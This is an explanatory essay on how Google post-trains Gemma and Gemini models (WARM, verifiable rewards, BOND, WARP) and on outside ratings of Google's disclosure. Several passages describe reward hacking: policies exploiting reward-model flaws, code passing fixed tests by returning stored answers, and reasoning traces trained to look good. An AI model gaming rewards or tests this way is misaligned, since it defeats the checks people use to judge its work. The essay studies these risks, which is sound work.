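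The Gemma 3 team applied WARM to a very different task, training a general assistant. It trained its reward models on human feedback and used an "improved" version of WARM that it did not describe. The summarisation results make it plausible that WARM reduced reward hacking in Gemma 3, but the team published no test of this. The post-training section of *Gemini 2.5* does not mention averaged reward models. The Gemini Team could easily have adopted its colleagues' method, but outsiders can't assume that it did.

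### Rewards that a program can check

Some answers can be scored without a reward model. For Gemma 3, the team rewarded solutions to mathematics problems that matched known answers, and used feedback from running the model's code. Such verifiable rewards contain no learned preference for bullet points or length that the policy could exploit.

Rewards based on checking answers or running tests can still go wrong. A model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a reward that checks only the number would reinforce that reasoning too. A program can also pass its tests without doing the task. If the tests for a sorting function use the same three lists every time, code that returns three stored answers will pass them all.

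Gemma 3's results fit the idea that verifiable rewards helped with mathematics. The table compares the 27B models of two generations.

| Benchmark | Ability | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | Mathematics | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Scores improved far more in mathematics than in programming, although the team used verifiable rewards for both. The team also changed the teacher and the pre-training data, so the scores don't show the effect of the rewards alone. Factual recall hardly improved, perhaps because it depends mostly on what the model learned in pre-training.

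For its mathematics rewards, the Gemma Team cited work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and by Lambert and colleagues. Both sources are from outside Google, and the passage does not credit Gemini, although the Gemma 1 report did when it described its reward function. Three months later, *Gemini 2.5* also reported "a focus on verifiable rewards". The two teams may have worked together on this, or each may have adopted a technique that was spreading through the field.

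### Model-written judgements and tasks with several steps

The Gemini Team paired verifiable rewards with "model-based generative rewards", a term it did not define. The term usually refers to a language model that writes an assessment of an answer before scoring it. For the wine-stained shirt, such a model might check whether the answer recommends cold water and warns against the tumble dryer. The model can score answers to questions that have no answer key, and developers can read its assessment when a score looks wrong.

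The Gemma 1 team also used a model to judge answers, but only to monitor and adjust the training. When the judgement serves as a reward, the policy is trained directly to maximize it, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with an ordinary reward model.

The Gemini Team also trained Gemini 2.5 in environments that required several actions and tool use. For example, a model might search for a flight, compare the results and make a booking, then receive a reward only at the end, based on whether it succeeded. Training has to use that reward to improve the whole series of decisions, including steps that looked unhelpful when the model took them.

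The Gemma 3 report describes no such environments, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention any. But the Gemma 4 results suggest that the team trained the model to use tools. On the retail part of Tau2, a test that simulates customer service with tools, Gemma 4 31B scored 86.4 and Gemma 3 27B scored 6.6. On the telecom part, they scored 69.3 and 3.1. A stronger base model and the new thinking mode must have contributed, but gains this large would be surprising without any training on similar tasks.

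### How the models learned to think

The Gemini Team applied reinforcement learning first to the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking of December 2024 and then across all the abilities of the 2.5 models. The 2.5 models adjust how long they think, up to a limit that users can set. Accuracy in mathematics, programming and science rose as the team raised that limit.

The policy probably writes several reasoning traces for the same problem, and training makes the ones that lead to the correct answer more likely. If checking a result or trying a second approach leads to correct answers more often, the policy learns to do so even if no example taught it to. The Gemini Team did not specify whether it rewarded only the final answers or also scored the traces. If it scored the traces, the models may have learned to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the traces less reliable as evidence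 of how the models reached their answers.

Google gave a little more detail for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length. Its reinforcement learning could use the same kinds of reasoning data as Gemini 3 Pro's. The model also had access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, so it could learn from these as well as from rewards for its own attempts.

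The Gemma Team has not disclosed how it trained Gemma 4's thinking mode. Gemma 4 may have learned to think through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as Gemini did, or by imitating reasoning traces written by a larger model. In its EU training summary for Gemma 4, Google listed both reinforcement learning data and synthetic data from Gemini 3 models, so the team may have combined the two approaches.

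Anyone who reads Gemma's traces to learn about Gemini's needs to know whether Gemma was trained to imitate those traces or learned mainly from rewards. If it imitated them, it would probably reproduce their style, including habits that don't help a smaller model. If it learned mainly from rewards, its reasoning style could be largely its own. Benchmark scores can't show which kind of training Google used. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored 37.5 on the AIME 2026 competition problems, well above Gemma 3 27B's 20.8, but either kind of training could have produced that gain.

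### Shared kinds of reward, undisclosed settings

The table shows where the two families' disclosures overlap.

| Source of the reward | Gemma | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human preferences | Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Gemini 1.0; probably 2.5, which lists reward modelling and human preference data |
| Several reward models averaged | Gemma 3 | Not mentioned in the post-training section for 2.5 |
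| Checks on mathematics answers and code | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 reports verifiable rewards without listing the tasks |
| Judgements written by a model | Gemma 1, only to monitor and tune training | Gemini 2.5, as a reward |
| Tasks with several steps and tools | Not reported | Gemini 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for thinking | Not disclosed for Gemma 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 2.5 |

Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 thus both use the two most important kinds of reward, human preferences and automatic checks. The automatic checks are probably the more similar of the two, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is the same for both families. Preferences depend on who rated which responses and under what instructions, and Google has not disclosed whether the families shared any ratings.

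The post-training sections also omit the relative weight of each reward, which can determine whether a model answers or refuses. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. If both rewards count equally, the full answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. If safety counts double, the refusal scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. Gemma and Gemini could therefore use identical reward models and still respond differently to this question because they weight the rewards differently.

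Google has not published the prompts for reinforcement learning either. The Gemma 2 team reused its SFT prompts, much as the Gemini 1.0 team had. The choice of prompts matters because the policy is trained only on its responses to them. If few prompts are likely to elicit flattery, for example, even an excellent reward model will do little to discourage it.

Neither family's reports state how much computing power Google used for reinforcement learning. The Gemini Team reported using more for Gemini 2.5 but gave no figure, and the Gemma 4 report counts only the chips used in pre-training. In the WARM experiments, training against the same reward model improved a policy at first and damaged it later, so the length of training can matter as much as the choice of reward. If Google trained Gemini for much longer than Gemma on the same rewards, Gemini could have learned to exploit flaws in them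 that Gemma did not.

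## Best-of-N distillation and the averaging of trained models

Once rewards determine which responses count as good, developers need an algorithm that trains the policy to produce more of them. The Gemma Team has replaced its algorithm since the first release. The original version of *Gemma*, from early 2024, describes a variant of REINFORCE, a 1992 method that makes a sampled response more likely when it earns a high reward and less likely when it earns a low one. The April 2024 revision, which covers Gemma 1.1, instead mentions an unnamed "novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

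Three months later, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) named the method Google had used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1. It was J-BOND, the practical version of the paper's Best-of-N Distillation (BOND). *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists "improved versions" of BOND, WARM (which averages reward models) and WARP (which averages policies).

| Gemma release | Reinforcement learning algorithm | Averaging of policies |
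|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | Variant of REINFORCE | None reported |
| Gemma 1.1 | J-BOND | Only inside J-BOND |
| Gemma 2 | "Similar" to Gemma 1.1's | Across training phases and settings |
| Gemma 3 | Improved BOND | Improved WARP |

*Gemma 2* lists 17 of the BOND paper's 20 authors and 8 of the WARP paper's 10 among its contributors. The two papers are therefore the closest thing to a first-hand account of how Gemma's reinforcement learning works.

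### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without further training. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. However, each answer takes about N times as much compute to produce. BOND moves this extra computation into training, where the policy learns to give on its first attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N sampling would have picked.

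To set that target, Sessa and colleagues worked out how often best-of-N sampling returns each possible response. The reference model, usually the model after SFT, writes the candidates. For a response y, let p be the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. If ties never occur, then

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · N · p^(N−1)

With N = 4, a response of median quality (p = 0.5) becomes half as likely, because 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. The best response (p = 1) becomes four times as likely. The table shows the changes for other responses and for N = 16.

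| Rank among the reference model's responses | Change with N = 4 | Change with N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | × 0.06 | Almost zero |
| Median | × 0.5 | × 0.0005 |
| 75th percentile | × 1.7 | × 0.2 |
| 90th percentile | × 2.9 | × 3.3 |
| Best | × 4 | × 16 |

Best-of-4 sampling therefore makes a response that beats three quarters of the alternatives more likely, but best-of-16 makes it much less likely. The full formula includes a correction because real models can write the same response twice.

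The formula also implies a limit on how far best-of-N sampling can move a model from its starting point, since no response can become more than N times as likely. Without ties, the KL divergence from the reference model is ln N − (N − 1)/N. That is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 4 and 1.84 nats for N = 16. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats.

Sessa and colleagues showed that best-of-N sampling is the exact solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with an unusual reward. Apart from a correction for ties, the reward is ln p, where p is the response's percentile written as a fraction. The strength of the KL penalty is 1/(N − 1), so a larger N lets the policy move further from its starting point. The logarithm makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. A response at the 1st percentile has a reward of −4.6, the median response has −0.7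 and the best has 0.

Because p depends only on rank, a response that scores far above the rest earns no more than one that narrowly beats them. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes BOND more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. It should help when a reward model exaggerates its scores, but it can't help when the model ranks responses wrongly. For example, if the reward model scores long answers higher, the best of 16 will usually be one of the longest.

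### From a target to a training algorithm

Developers had already fine-tuned models on the winners of best-of-N sampling, as Meta did for Llama 2. This kind of SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which, as in distillation, favours a spread-out policy, while reverse KL favours a narrow one whose answers may become near-identical. BOND combines them in the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average with a weight w between 0 and 1:

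(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

Sessa and colleagues tested three values of w on news summaries, with a small T5 model as the policy and N = 8. With w = 0.5, the policy came close to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures. The rank of its summaries improved about as much as with pure reverse KL, and more than with pure forward KL.

Choosing N is harder. A large N sets a more ambitious target, but it requires more samples and eventually encourages reward hacking. It also magnifies errors in p, which is estimated from a limited number of responses. If the estimate is 0.95 for a response whose true p is 0.90, the best-of-4 target for that response is 18% too high and the best-of-16 target is 125% too high.

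The researchers solve this by repeating best-of-N with a small N. Choosing the better of two responses, each of which was already the better of two, gives the best of four, so five rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-32. In each round, the policy learns to match the better of two responses from an anchor, which is a lagging copy of itself. On the summarisation task, policies trained with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, and those with a smaller N stopped sooner. The iterative version kept improving, and at a given level of reward it was no further from the reference model than they were.

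J-BOND reduces this to a procedure that needs only three responses per prompt:

1. The anchor writes two responses and the policy writes one.
2. Training makes the better of the anchor's two responses more likely, as SFT would.
3. If the policy's response scores below both of the anchor's, it receives a penalty of ln 16, about 2.77. Otherwise it receives none.
4. Further penalties discourage the policy from moving away from the anchor.
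5. The anchor's weights move a small step towards the policy's, typically 2% of the distance.

The number 16 gives a median response the right penalty on average. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of ln 16, or ln 2, which matches the ideal reward of ln 0.5. At the 10th percentile, the average penalty is 2.25, close to the ideal 2.30. At the 1st percentile it is 2.72 instead of 4.61, so J-BOND penalizes the very worst responses less than exact BOND would. That could matter for safety, where rare and very bad answers do the most harm.

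### How J-BOND performed on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues tried J-BOND on the 2B and 7B Gemma models, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. On the 7B model, they compared it with REINFORCE at four KL penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE was sensitive to this setting, and a strong penalty kept the reward low. With J-BOND, they didn't have to choose a strength in advance. Its reward rose throughout training while the policy moved steadily away from the SFT model, and at a given KL divergence from that model, its reward was higher than in any REINFORCE run.

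The BOND paper also compared two ways of moving the anchor. Moving it a small step after every update led to the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with much less drift. On the 2B model, a faster anchor raised the reward sooner, while a stronger additional penalty slowed the drift and improved the balance between reward and drift.

All these results use scores from the same reward model that trained the policies, so a higher score could reflect better answers or answers that exploit the reward model. Human judgements of the released models are a partial check. The 7B Gemma's win rate against Mistral 7B on safety prompts rose from 58% for version 1.0, trained with REINFORCE, to 63.5% for version 1.1, trained with J-BOND. But the two releases may have differed in more than the training algorithm.

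### Three kinds of averaging in WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same trade-off between reward and drift by averaging policies. A policy learns little from its rewards if it stays close to the SFT model, but if it moves far away, it may forget what it learned in pre-training, exploit the reward model, or give less varied answers, to the point of systematically refusing.

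Averaging works because the policies share a starting point, as WARM's reward models do. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models that share one tend to lie in the same region of low error, but careless merging often makes them interfere with one another.

WARP first changes the KL penalty. Standard RLHF penalises distance from the fixed SFT model, whereas WARP penalises distance from a moving average of the policy's own weights, much as J-BOND does:

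θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the SFT model's share of the anchor falls to 37% after 100 training steps and to less than 0.01% after 1,000. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the SFT model at the start and lets it move further away later.

Ramé and colleagues compared this moving anchor with fixed ones on Gemma 7B. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, largely through reward hacking, and they stopped the run after about 1,000 steps because the KL divergence had reached 200. Best-of-N sampling would need an N of roughly 10⁸⁷ to drift that far. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 under a penalty strength of 0.1 and about −0.46 under 0.01. The moving anchor let the reward rise further and gave a better balance between reward and drift.

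The next step merges two or more policies, each trained separately from the same starting model. The researchers varied only the order of the prompts between runs. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the starting weights, and Ω the angle between those changes. WARP combines them by spherical interpolation:

θ_merged = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

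Here λ sets the balance between the runs, and the calculation treats each of the model's 28 layers separately. The changes were almost perpendicular, although both runs used the same prompts and reward model. With Ω = 90° and λ = 0.5, each change is multiplied by 0.71, and the merged change is as large as either original. A plain average would multiply each by 0.5 and make the merged change 29% smaller, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. In the experiments, spherical interpolation produced a higher reward than plain averaging or either policy alone, but also slightly more drift.

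Finally, WARP moves the merged policy part of the way back to the starting model:

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

The researchers usually set η to 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change. This reduced drift proportionally more than it reduced reward. By varying η, they obtained models with more reward for the same drift than the separate policies had at any point in their training. The new model then becomes the starting point for another round.

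This last step affects how much of a teacher's behaviour a student keeps. Gemma 3 also learned from a large teacher in post-training. If that distillation came before the reinforcement learning, and the team then pulled its policies back towards their starting point as in WARP, the released models would keep more of the teacher's behaviour than after ordinary reinforcement learning. If the teacher was a Gemini model, WARP would tend to keep Gemma closer to Gemini, even if Google never used WARP on Gemini.

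### What averaging gained on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues compared their policies with models from the French developer Mistral AI on prompts not used in training. Scores run from −1.5 to 1.5, and a positive score means the Gemma policy won on average.

| Opponent | Gemma 7B 1.0 | Gemma 7B 1.1 | REINFORCE with a moving anchor | WARP, one round | WARP, three rounds | WARP, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
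| Mistral 7B v1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B v2 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Gemma 1.1, trained with J-BOND, did almost exactly as well as a policy trained with REINFORCE and a moving anchor. J-BOND also uses a moving anchor, but the REINFORCE baseline in the BOND paper used a fixed one, so much of J-BOND's advantage over that baseline may have come from the anchor rather than from imitating best-of-N sampling. The evidence is indirect, because Gemma 1.1 may have had different data or a different reward model. Running both algorithms with the same anchor would show whether the anchor explains the advantage.

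Three rounds of WARP added between 0.08 and 0.11 points to the REINFORCE policy's scores, and further rounds added nothing. With two runs per round, those three rounds took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as one run of 9,000. The table has no single run of equal total length, so some of the gain could come from the longer training alone. The researchers regarded the extra training as an advantage because it lets developers use more computing power to improve post-training without making the finished model slower to use.

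On standard benchmarks, the third-round model's largest gain over Gemma 1.1 was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 55.6 to 66.8. It rose from 25.6 to 31.0 on the harder MATH problems and from 39.0 to 45.4 on the programming test MBPP. On MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, it rose only from 56.4 to 57.6. Here too, the two finished models may differ in more than averaging.

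Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to serve as an independent check. They cautioned that WARP does not solve other problems of RLHF and that repeated rounds would require repeated safety assessments.

Other researchers have found related techniques useful. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, used an averaged model as the reference for the penalty, and their method consistently beat PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on a Llama, a Mistral and a small Gemma model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also penalises distance from a moving average in its RLHF experiments on a 9B Gemma model, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) builds a reinforcement learning method around such a moving anchor. Because moving anchors are now fairly common, finding one in both Gemma and Gemini would be only weak evidence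 of a shared recipe.

### How Gemma 2 averaged its models

The Gemma 2 team described its averaging in two sentences. It averaged the models obtained after each phase of post-training, and also models from runs of the pipeline with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It cited "Ramé et al., 2024" for the averaging across hyperparameters. Ramé was the first author of both the WARM and WARP papers that year, but the bibliography of *Gemma 2* lists only WARP. The citation is therefore about merging policies, and is no evidence that Gemma 2's reward model was an average.

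Gemma 2's procedure, as the team described it, was simpler than WARP. In the main WARP experiments, the runs differed only in the order of the prompts, although the WARP paper also suggested varying the hyperparameters. Doing so adds almost no training for a team that is already tuning them, because it uses runs that would otherwise be discarded. The Gemma 2 team mentioned neither spherical interpolation nor repeated rounds, and the word "average" suggests a plain average, which would have pulled the merged model towards its starting point.

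The sentence about phases is ambiguous. The team may have averaged several SFT models and later done the same with several RLHF models. Or it may have averaged the SFT model with the RLHF model, which would be the same as WARP's final step with η = 0.5 and would have undone half of the change from reinforcement learning. How strongly human preferences shaped Gemma 2 depends partly on which of these the team did. The team also published no comparison with an unmerged model, so the benefit of averaging for Gemma 2 is unknown.

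### Does Google also train Gemini this way?

The post-training section of *Gemini 2.5* names no reinforcement learning algorithm. The Gemini Team credited algorithmic changes with keeping long training runs stable, and Sessa and colleagues found that a moving anchor makes training more stable. But many other techniques also improve stability, so this similarity is very weak evidence that Gemini uses BOND or WARP.

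Sessa and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues all mentioned Gemini, but neither group said that Google had trained it with their method. Sessa and colleagues listed the models that Google had fine-tuned with J-BOND, which were Gemma 1.1, CodeGemma 1.1 (which specialises in programming) and RecurrentGemma (which has a different architecture). They mentioned Gemini only as an example of a model trained in the usual three stages. Ramé and colleagues named Gemini as an example of a conversational agent and took the scale for their comparisons from the Gemini 1.5 report. These omissions are only slight evidence that Gemini didn't use either method before mid-2024, because Google has good commercial reasons to keep its staff from describing how it trains Gemini.

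The wording of the first Gemma report is similarly suggestive. The team wrote that it trained the reward function "similarly to Gemini", but the next sentence, which describes the algorithm that trains the policy, does not compare it to Gemini's.

The best evidence in favour is that Léonard Hussenot, who co-wrote the BOND and WARP papers and leads the Gemma post-training team, has also worked on Gemini. He writes on his website that he contributed to the post-training recipe of "numerous versions of Bard and Gemini". This is moderately strong evidence that ideas pass between the two teams, but weaker evidence about any particular algorithm, since he names neither the methods nor the versions. Some of this work must predate both papers, which appeared after Google retired the Bard name in February 2024.

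Johan Ferret also worked on both papers. His activity on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, includes the Gemini 1.0 report alongside the Gemma, WARM and WARP papers. This adds very little evidence, because even if he contributed to the Gemini report, its many authors did work ranging from hardware to safety testing.

BOND avoids the need to sample several answers for each user. This saves more compute as the number of users grows, which would make BOND attractive for Gemini. WARP needs several complete training runs per round, which is feasible for a small Gemma model but takes much more compute for a model the size of Gemini Pro. If Google uses WARP on any Gemini models, the smaller Flash models seem the most likely candidates.

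It is plausible that Google has trained some Gemini models with a moving anchor or merged policies, but there is less reason to think it has used BOND. Researchers who use Gemma to study a side effect of either method, such as less varied answers, should test Gemini too before concluding that it has the same side effect.

### What "improved versions" leaves out

The Gemma team did not explain how it improved BOND or WARP for Gemma 3. BOND may have needed at least one change, because the published method ranks responses by a single reward model's score and assumes that ties are rare. Gemma 3 also used rewards for correct mathematics answers and working code, and such rewards often take only two values, right or wrong.

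Suppose that both the policy and the anchor solve a hard problem 20% of the time. J-BOND penalises a wrong answer from the policy only if both of the anchor's answers are right, which happens 4% of the time. The other part of the algorithm imitates the better of the anchor's two responses, which would be correct 36% of the time. The Gemma 3 team may have redesigned the penalty, sampled more responses per problem, or combined the different rewards into one score before ranking. These choices would produce different models, and the Gemma 3 report does not say which the team made.

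The team did not disclose its settings for WARP either, including how many policies it merged, how many rounds it ran, and η. The value of η matters most for anyone studying the model's behaviour, since it determines how much of the change from reinforcement learning remained in the final weights. At 0.3, the model would keep less than a third of the change from its last round, and at 1 it would keep all of it.

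An outside team could run the published versions of J-BOND and WARP on a Gemma 3 PT model, using its own prompts and reward model. If the result fell short of Google's IT model, the team couldn't tell whether the cause was the algorithm, the data or the rewards. Subtracting the released PT weights from the IT weights gives the total change from post-training. But Google has not released the models in between, so researchers can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning, or find out how many policies went into the final average.

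## How outside reviewers rate Google's disclosure

Most large AI companies, including Google, withhold many details of their post-training. Outside ratings help show how far Google differs from the rest. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored Google twice for Gemini, and the European Open Source AI Index has assessed Gemma 3. The two indexes use different criteria, so their results can't show whether Google documents Gemini or Gemma better.

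### How the Stanford index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

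For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to choose its flagship model and submit a report on it. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreeing 85% of the time, and companies could then contest the scores or disclose more. Through this process, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A score therefore depends partly on how willing a company is to answer questions.

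Google submitted Gemini 1.0 Ultra and scored 47, against an average of 58. Developers disclosed least about the resources behind their models, earning 46% of the available points in that area. They still disclosed little about human labour and access to training data, and had made very little progress on publishing evaluations of their safety mitigations. These gaps matter for post-training, which relies on paid raters, collected examples and safety training.

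### Google's score for Gemini 2.5

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Google 41 points for Gemini 2.5, six fewer than in 2024. The researchers had largely rewritten the test, so the drop doesn't show that Google had become more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some standards also rose. In 2024, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically targeted in post-training.

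Google's score fell from 47 to 41, while the average fell from 58 to 41, so Google went from 11 points below the average to level with it. Part of this relative improvement came from xAI and Midjourney, which lowered the average by entering the index with 14 points each. Klyman, a member of the index team, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

Google did well on topics that concern its customers. It earned 88% of the points for how it releases models and all the points for safeguards offered to developers and users. It earned 33% for how it acquires data and none for the data's properties or for basic information about the model, such as its size.

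The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) contains Google's answers and the reviewers' decisions. The table covers nine indicators that bear directly on post-training.

| Indicator | Google's answer for Gemini 2.5 | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of synthetic data | Gemini 1.5 and 2.X models | Yes |
| Purpose of synthetic data | Finding harmful behaviour, revising responses, supplying prompts for reinforcement learning | Yes |
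| Sources of new human-written data | Withheld for safety and security | No |
| Instructions to data workers | General guidelines on responsible sourcing | No |
| Stages of training | Data filtering and pre-training, SFT, RLHF | Yes |
| Capabilities targeted in post-training | Strengths and observed improvements | No |
| Models it derives from | "The next iteration" in the Gemini 2.0 series | No |
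| Safety measures in post-training | SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Effect of those measures | Comparisons between model versions | No |

The answers add a little to Google's reports. Google wrote that it uses reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably a model that judges responses. Google also generates some of the prompts for its reward models and reinforcement learning by having models interact.

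Yes-or-no scoring hides large differences in detail. Google earned the point for training stages with a three-item list that could describe almost any assistant. The Gemma 3 report names BOND, WARM and WARP, but no indicator specifically rewards naming an algorithm, so that detail might not have earned Gemma a higher score.

The index is stricter about a model's origins. A developer passes this indicator only if it names the models its own was derived from and explains the method, such as distillation. The Gemma Team has said it used distillation but has not named the post-training teacher, so Gemma 3 would probably fail, as Gemini 2.5 did.

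Google lost the point for the effect of its safety measures because it compared different models instead of testing one model before and after safety training. Google had published roughly this kind of before-and-after comparison for factual accuracy in the Gemini 1.0 report.

### Open weights without open data

The Stanford scores don't cover Gemma, because Google chose Gemini as its flagship. When the researchers asked about open weights, Google cited Gemma 3 but received no point for it.

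A developer can publish a model's weights without being open about how it trained the model. Stanford CRFM's online summary of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading open-weight developers, scored only 32 and 26, below Google's 41 for a closed model.

The European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit resource maintained by academics and volunteers at Radboud University, rates each part of a release separately. Its reviewers found no details of Gemma 3's pre-training or instruction-tuning data, and no code for either stage of training. They also found no datasheet, a standard document that describes how a dataset was made, and no peer-reviewed paper. They were satisfied with the model card and with the technical report's description of the architecture.

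"No details" is a little harsh, since the Gemma Team disclosed the size of its pre-training data and described its filters. But the index requires comprehensive documentation of the data sources, and Gemma 3's documentation falls far short of that.

The reviewers also marked Gemma 3 down for using Google's own licence, which restricted how people could use the model. Google DeepMind switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, for Gemma 4. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* called the earlier terms "horrible", welcomed the change, and predicted that it would greatly increase adoption.

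The new licence changes what people may do with Gemma but gives no new information about how Google trained it. Gemma 4 would still not fully meet the European index's licence criterion, which covers the data and training code as well as the weights.

### What complete disclosure looks like

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, discloses much more about its OLMo models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, gave OLMo 89 points in its openness index, the highest score at launch. With OLMo 3, Ai2 released its training data and software, full details of how it trained the model to reason, and Dolci, its post-training dataset.

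| Component | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Available after accepting Google's terms | Available | Available |
| Licence | Google's own terms | Apache 2.0 | Permissive |
| Pre-training data | Not released | Not released | Released |
| Post-training data | Not released | Not released | Released |
| Training code | Not released | Model card has only code for running the model | Released |

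A researcher who notices that OLMo refuses a harmless request can search the training examples in Dolci for similar refusals, count them, remove them, and retrain the model to see whether the refusals stop. With Gemma, the researcher can observe the same behaviour and find the activations associated with it, but can't trace it to particular training examples.

Companies can also go at least part of the way to complete disclosure. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 on the same index, partly because Nvidia released post-training datasets. Artificial Analysis described OpenAI's gpt-oss models as having open weights and an Apache 2.0 licence but "minimal disclosure otherwise". Gemma 4 is similarly open, although its technical report describes the architecture and some of the training.

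Researchers can use OLMo to study how a known change in post-training affects a model. But Ai2 chose OLMo's data and methods, so OLMo provides no direct evidence about Google's and cannot replace Gemma in research on Gemini.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over Google's disclosure was about timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break Google's promises, including those made to the US government, through the G7 and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that the report was forthcoming.

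Google published a card later that month. In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected that the card contained minimal information and came out weeks after the model, which he said made it impossible to verify that Google was keeping its safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, who works on AI safety policy, noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also not released a report for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

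The full technical report followed on 17 June. It contained much more about safety testing, which partly addressed Wildeford's complaint about detail but not the one about timing. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called the card and report "significantly delayed" and noted that British lawmakers had questioned Google about its commitments.

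The critics had a strong case on timing, because people were already using the model and had to decide whether to trust it before they could read about its tests. The dispute is less relevant to Gemini's post-training recipe, because the critics mainly wanted safety results. Google could publish every model card on time and still reveal almost nothing about its reward models or instruction data.

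### Later releases

Google now seems to prepare at least some model cards in time for general release, as the date on Gemini 4 Argon's card suggests.

Google published no technical report for Gemini 3, although it had promised one for each model family. Outsiders may therefore learn less about how Google trains Gemini, even if they may learn about its safety tests sooner than they did in early 2025.

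The three-month wait for Gemma 4's full report was arguably more serious than a similar delay for Gemini, because Google can't recall an open model if readers find a problem in the report.

Wan and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to improve disclosure of training data, but the summaries Google has published under it add little about post-training.

### Arguments for withholding the recipe

Google gave the Stanford researchers two main reasons for withholding information, security and competition. On security, it argued that detailed reporting on training data could help attackers steal private information or carry out data poisoning (planting harmful examples for a model to learn from). On competition, it wrote that figures for computing power, combined with details of the architecture and data, could reveal trade secrets, and that publishing a model's cost would expose the company's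 research investments and product plans.

The poisoning argument is weaker for post-training than for pre-training. Anyone can publish a web page that Google might collect, but outsiders can't easily add to the examples that Google's contractors or models write. Users' chats are an exception, because an attacker could write them.

Publishing safety examples could also help attackers find harmful requests that the examples don't cover. Keeping the examples secret does little to protect Gemma, since anyone with the weights can train its refusals away, but it gives Gemini more protection. If Google trains both families on the same safety examples, publishing them would help people attack Gemini, so Google would have a reason to withhold them even for Gemma.

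Wan and colleagues doubt that security justifies as much secrecy as companies claim. They point out that Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, despite citing security as a reason not to answer other questions. They think a company can describe such measures in general terms with little or no loss of security.

Competition is a more convincing reason to withhold post-training data than to withhold every method. The data are expensive to produce and easy to copy, while Google's researchers have already published the methods BOND, WARM and WARP in enough detail for competitors to use them.

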